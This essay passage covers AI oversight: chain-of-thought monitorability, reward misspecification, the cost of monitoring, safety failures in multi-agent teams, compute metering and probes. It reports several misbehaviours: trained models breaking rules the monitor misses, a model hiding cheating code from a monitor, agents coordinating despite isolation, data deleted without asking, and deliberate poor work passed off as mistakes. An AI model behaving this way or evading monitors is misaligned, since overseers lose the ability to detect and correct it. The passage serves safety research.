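Ryan Greenblatt and Jakub Pachocki, who both co-wrote the 2025 paper, disagreed in public about Astra. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Greenblatt, who found it "extremely concerning" that the model seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics without writing out its reasoning. Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting "a race into unmonitorability". According to Fortune (2026), he expected monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. OpenAI's data give him some support, because Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement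 learning and was associated with its better immediate answers. If he is right, avoiding looped models won't be enough to keep reasoning readable.

### How training changes the reasoning

Reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning less informative even when nobody intends it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models from the same starting point. They rewarded one model in each pair for doing what the prompt asked and the other for doing something else. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the flawed reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the prompt asked for correct code, but the flawed reward went to programs that passed some tests and failed others.

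Models trained with the flawed rewards broke the stated rules in 87% of runs on average, compared with 5% for the control models. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations. Some models reasoned about how to stay within the length limit, then wrote answers three times as long as it allowed. They had learned to discuss the prompt and to pursue the reward, but training had not connected the two.

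These violations needed no planning, since a model can write too many words without working out how. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about hard tasks, but it does show that overseers can't rely on a model's habit of explaining itself. That is a warning for work like the hospital's recommendation, where any reward for a good report will be partly wrong.

Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had a language model infer from training examples what the reward favoured and describe it in a sentence, which they added to the prompt. Models trained this way mentioned the real objective in their reasoning much more often, and monitoring scores rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

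Cutting costs can also remove information. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly. On graduate-level science questions, its reasoning shrank from about 71 sentences to 24. Another model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was, and the score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. That is a drop of about 8%, a small loss for a much cheaper system. But the rating measures whether a reader can follow how the model reached its answer, which is easier than noticing that a model is misbehaving.

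Anwar and colleagues then rewarded the model for reasoning that made its own answer easier to predict, without telling it what any monitor would look for. This recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the token savings. They also applied the method to a small model that had learned to conceal faulty code from a monitor. The share of its solutions that were cheats fell from 86% to 27%. The monitor caught 37% of the remaining cheats, up from 1%, but still missed most of them. Nobody knows whether the effect would survive further training on a leading model.

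Korbak and colleagues had asked companies to publish such measurements and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI published them for Astra, and released it anyway because its other tests suggested that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol. TNW notes that companies which signed the EU's Code of Practice must also send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. The report must include five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test. If a model has stopped reasoning in text, officials won't be able to see from those samples why it gave its answers.

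### A few costly copies or many cheap ones

Even if only a few copies of the first AGI can run, overseers could not feasibly read everything that a single laborious copy writes. Its 50 million tokens are about 37.5 million words, which would take a person more than 300 working days to read at 238 words a minute. The quick system's 50,000 tokens would take about two and a half hours.

A data centre also generates the same amount of text, 50 billion tokens a day, whether it runs a million quick copies or a thousand laborious ones. Only another AI system could read it all. But the quick copies would finish a million reports a day, and the laborious ones a thousand. If each report took an hour to review, the quick copies' reports would require 125,000 people working eight-hour days, while the laborious copies' would require 125. With so few laborious copies, people could therefore check every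 result, though they couldn't read all the reasoning behind it.

With automatic monitoring, people look only at what the monitor flags. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own coding tasks with Astra, and its monitor flagged 34 for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking. At that rate, a million tasks a day would produce about 630 serious flags, which 80 people could investigate if each flag took an hour. A thousand tasks a day would produce about two serious flags every three days. The monitor also flagged 13.6% of tasks for minor problems, or 136,000 in a million, which is too many for people to investigate. These tasks were single turns in longer conversations, so a full day's work would probably produce more flags.

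Monitoring costs money too. OpenAI has extended it to all external use of Astra where the model uses tools, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". TNW puts the cost of monitoring the company's own systems at 20% of their computation. At that rate, monitoring would add 50 cents to the quick system's report and $500 to the laborious system's, as much as the analyst earns in a day. A company trying to bring an expensive AGI's cost below the analyst's wage would be tempted to monitor less of its work.

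### When one system is a team

A single AGI that is expensive to run may consist of many agents, and the group can behave badly even if each agent behaves well on its own. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents had coordinated even though they were supposed to be isolated from each other.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) studied a less dramatic problem, in which agents cooperate on an ordinary job and nobody takes responsibility for the result. They gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, and ran each arrangement about 30 times. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the manager split the job into eight parts.

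In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each, which averages $1,080 across all 100 patients. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. A second task set up a similar conflict between avoiding misinformation and attracting views in a news recommender.

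The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on safety than a single agent using the same model.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing a single agent, or even by testing a team on a different task.

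To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Each programmer tended to stay within its own part, and those that saw a problem sometimes ignored it or treated it as somebody else's. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. They explained much less in the news task, where the link was consistent only for Opus 4.7.

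The obvious remedies were unreliable. Adding a group chat helped some models but not others. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system, and neither did making every programmer responsible for safety.

Putting one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, worked much better. Results were most reliable when the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work. With both measures, teams did about as well as single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, teams came within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind. The specification seemed to make agents more cautious in their own parts, while the safety lead made sure somebody tested the whole program.

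A similar arrangement helped in a third set of tasks, where teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's score for ethical conduct above a single agent's.

The experiments cover only Claude models, and the safety score rewards caution without counting its downsides, so a program that treated every patient would get a perfect score. The results are still relevant to the case for scaffolds. The researchers could diagnose the problem because the agents' work was recorded, and could reduce it by rewriting instructions, as the essay on language models predicted. But readable messages didn't make the teams safe until someone was responsible for acting on them.

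### Metering the computation

A meter on the chips records all the computation each job uses, including any extra loops, whatever the model writes.

Metering is more informative when an AGI needs a lot of compute. In a data centre with room for a thousand laborious copies, one unauthorised copy would use 0.1% of the capacity. An unauthorised quick copy would use a thousandth as much, making it far harder to notice. Even 0.1% might not stand out as a surge, so metering would probably work better if the company matched all the computation its chips performed against a list of approved jobs and investigated any difference.

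This can't show that an approved job is harmless. Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud companies combine signals. If a classifier flagged dangerous content and the same customer's compute use jumped, the company might have grounds to inspect the relevant logs, unless the activity fitted a verified customer's legitimate work. Neither signal alone would justify an inspection, and the legal and privacy problems would remain even with both.

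### Methods that work in both cases

The simplest way to oversee a model without needing it to explain itself is to watch what it does. OpenAI found that many severe kinds of misbehaviour involved actions so destructive that a monitor could flag them without seeing any reasoning. This works for both kinds of AGI, as does requiring a person's approval before any irreversible action. Watching actions reveals much less when a model deliberately does poor work, because this can look just like an honest mistake.

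Overseers can also monitor the model's internal activity. Anwar and colleagues trained a simple statistical probe to predict, from a small model's internal activity partway through its reasoning, whether its answer to a harmful request would be safe. On three benchmarks, the probe was 4 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the better of two monitors that read the reasoning, even before any training to make the model easier to monitor. But a probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect, so it is poorly suited to catching behaviour nobody has anticipated. The experiment also doesn't show how well the probe would work when the model answers immediately.

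Overseers could also question the model afterwards. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that asking follow-up questions, and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the replies, made misbehaviour easier to detect. Overseers could ask such questions of a system that had answered immediately, although the system might invent a justification.

Whoever receives the work can also check the result. In the sepsis experiment, testing a program on 100 patient records that the agents had not used for training revealed how many cases it missed, whether one agent or nine had built it. The hospital has no such records for a scanner it hasn't bought, so someone there would still have to check the report's figures before signing the order.
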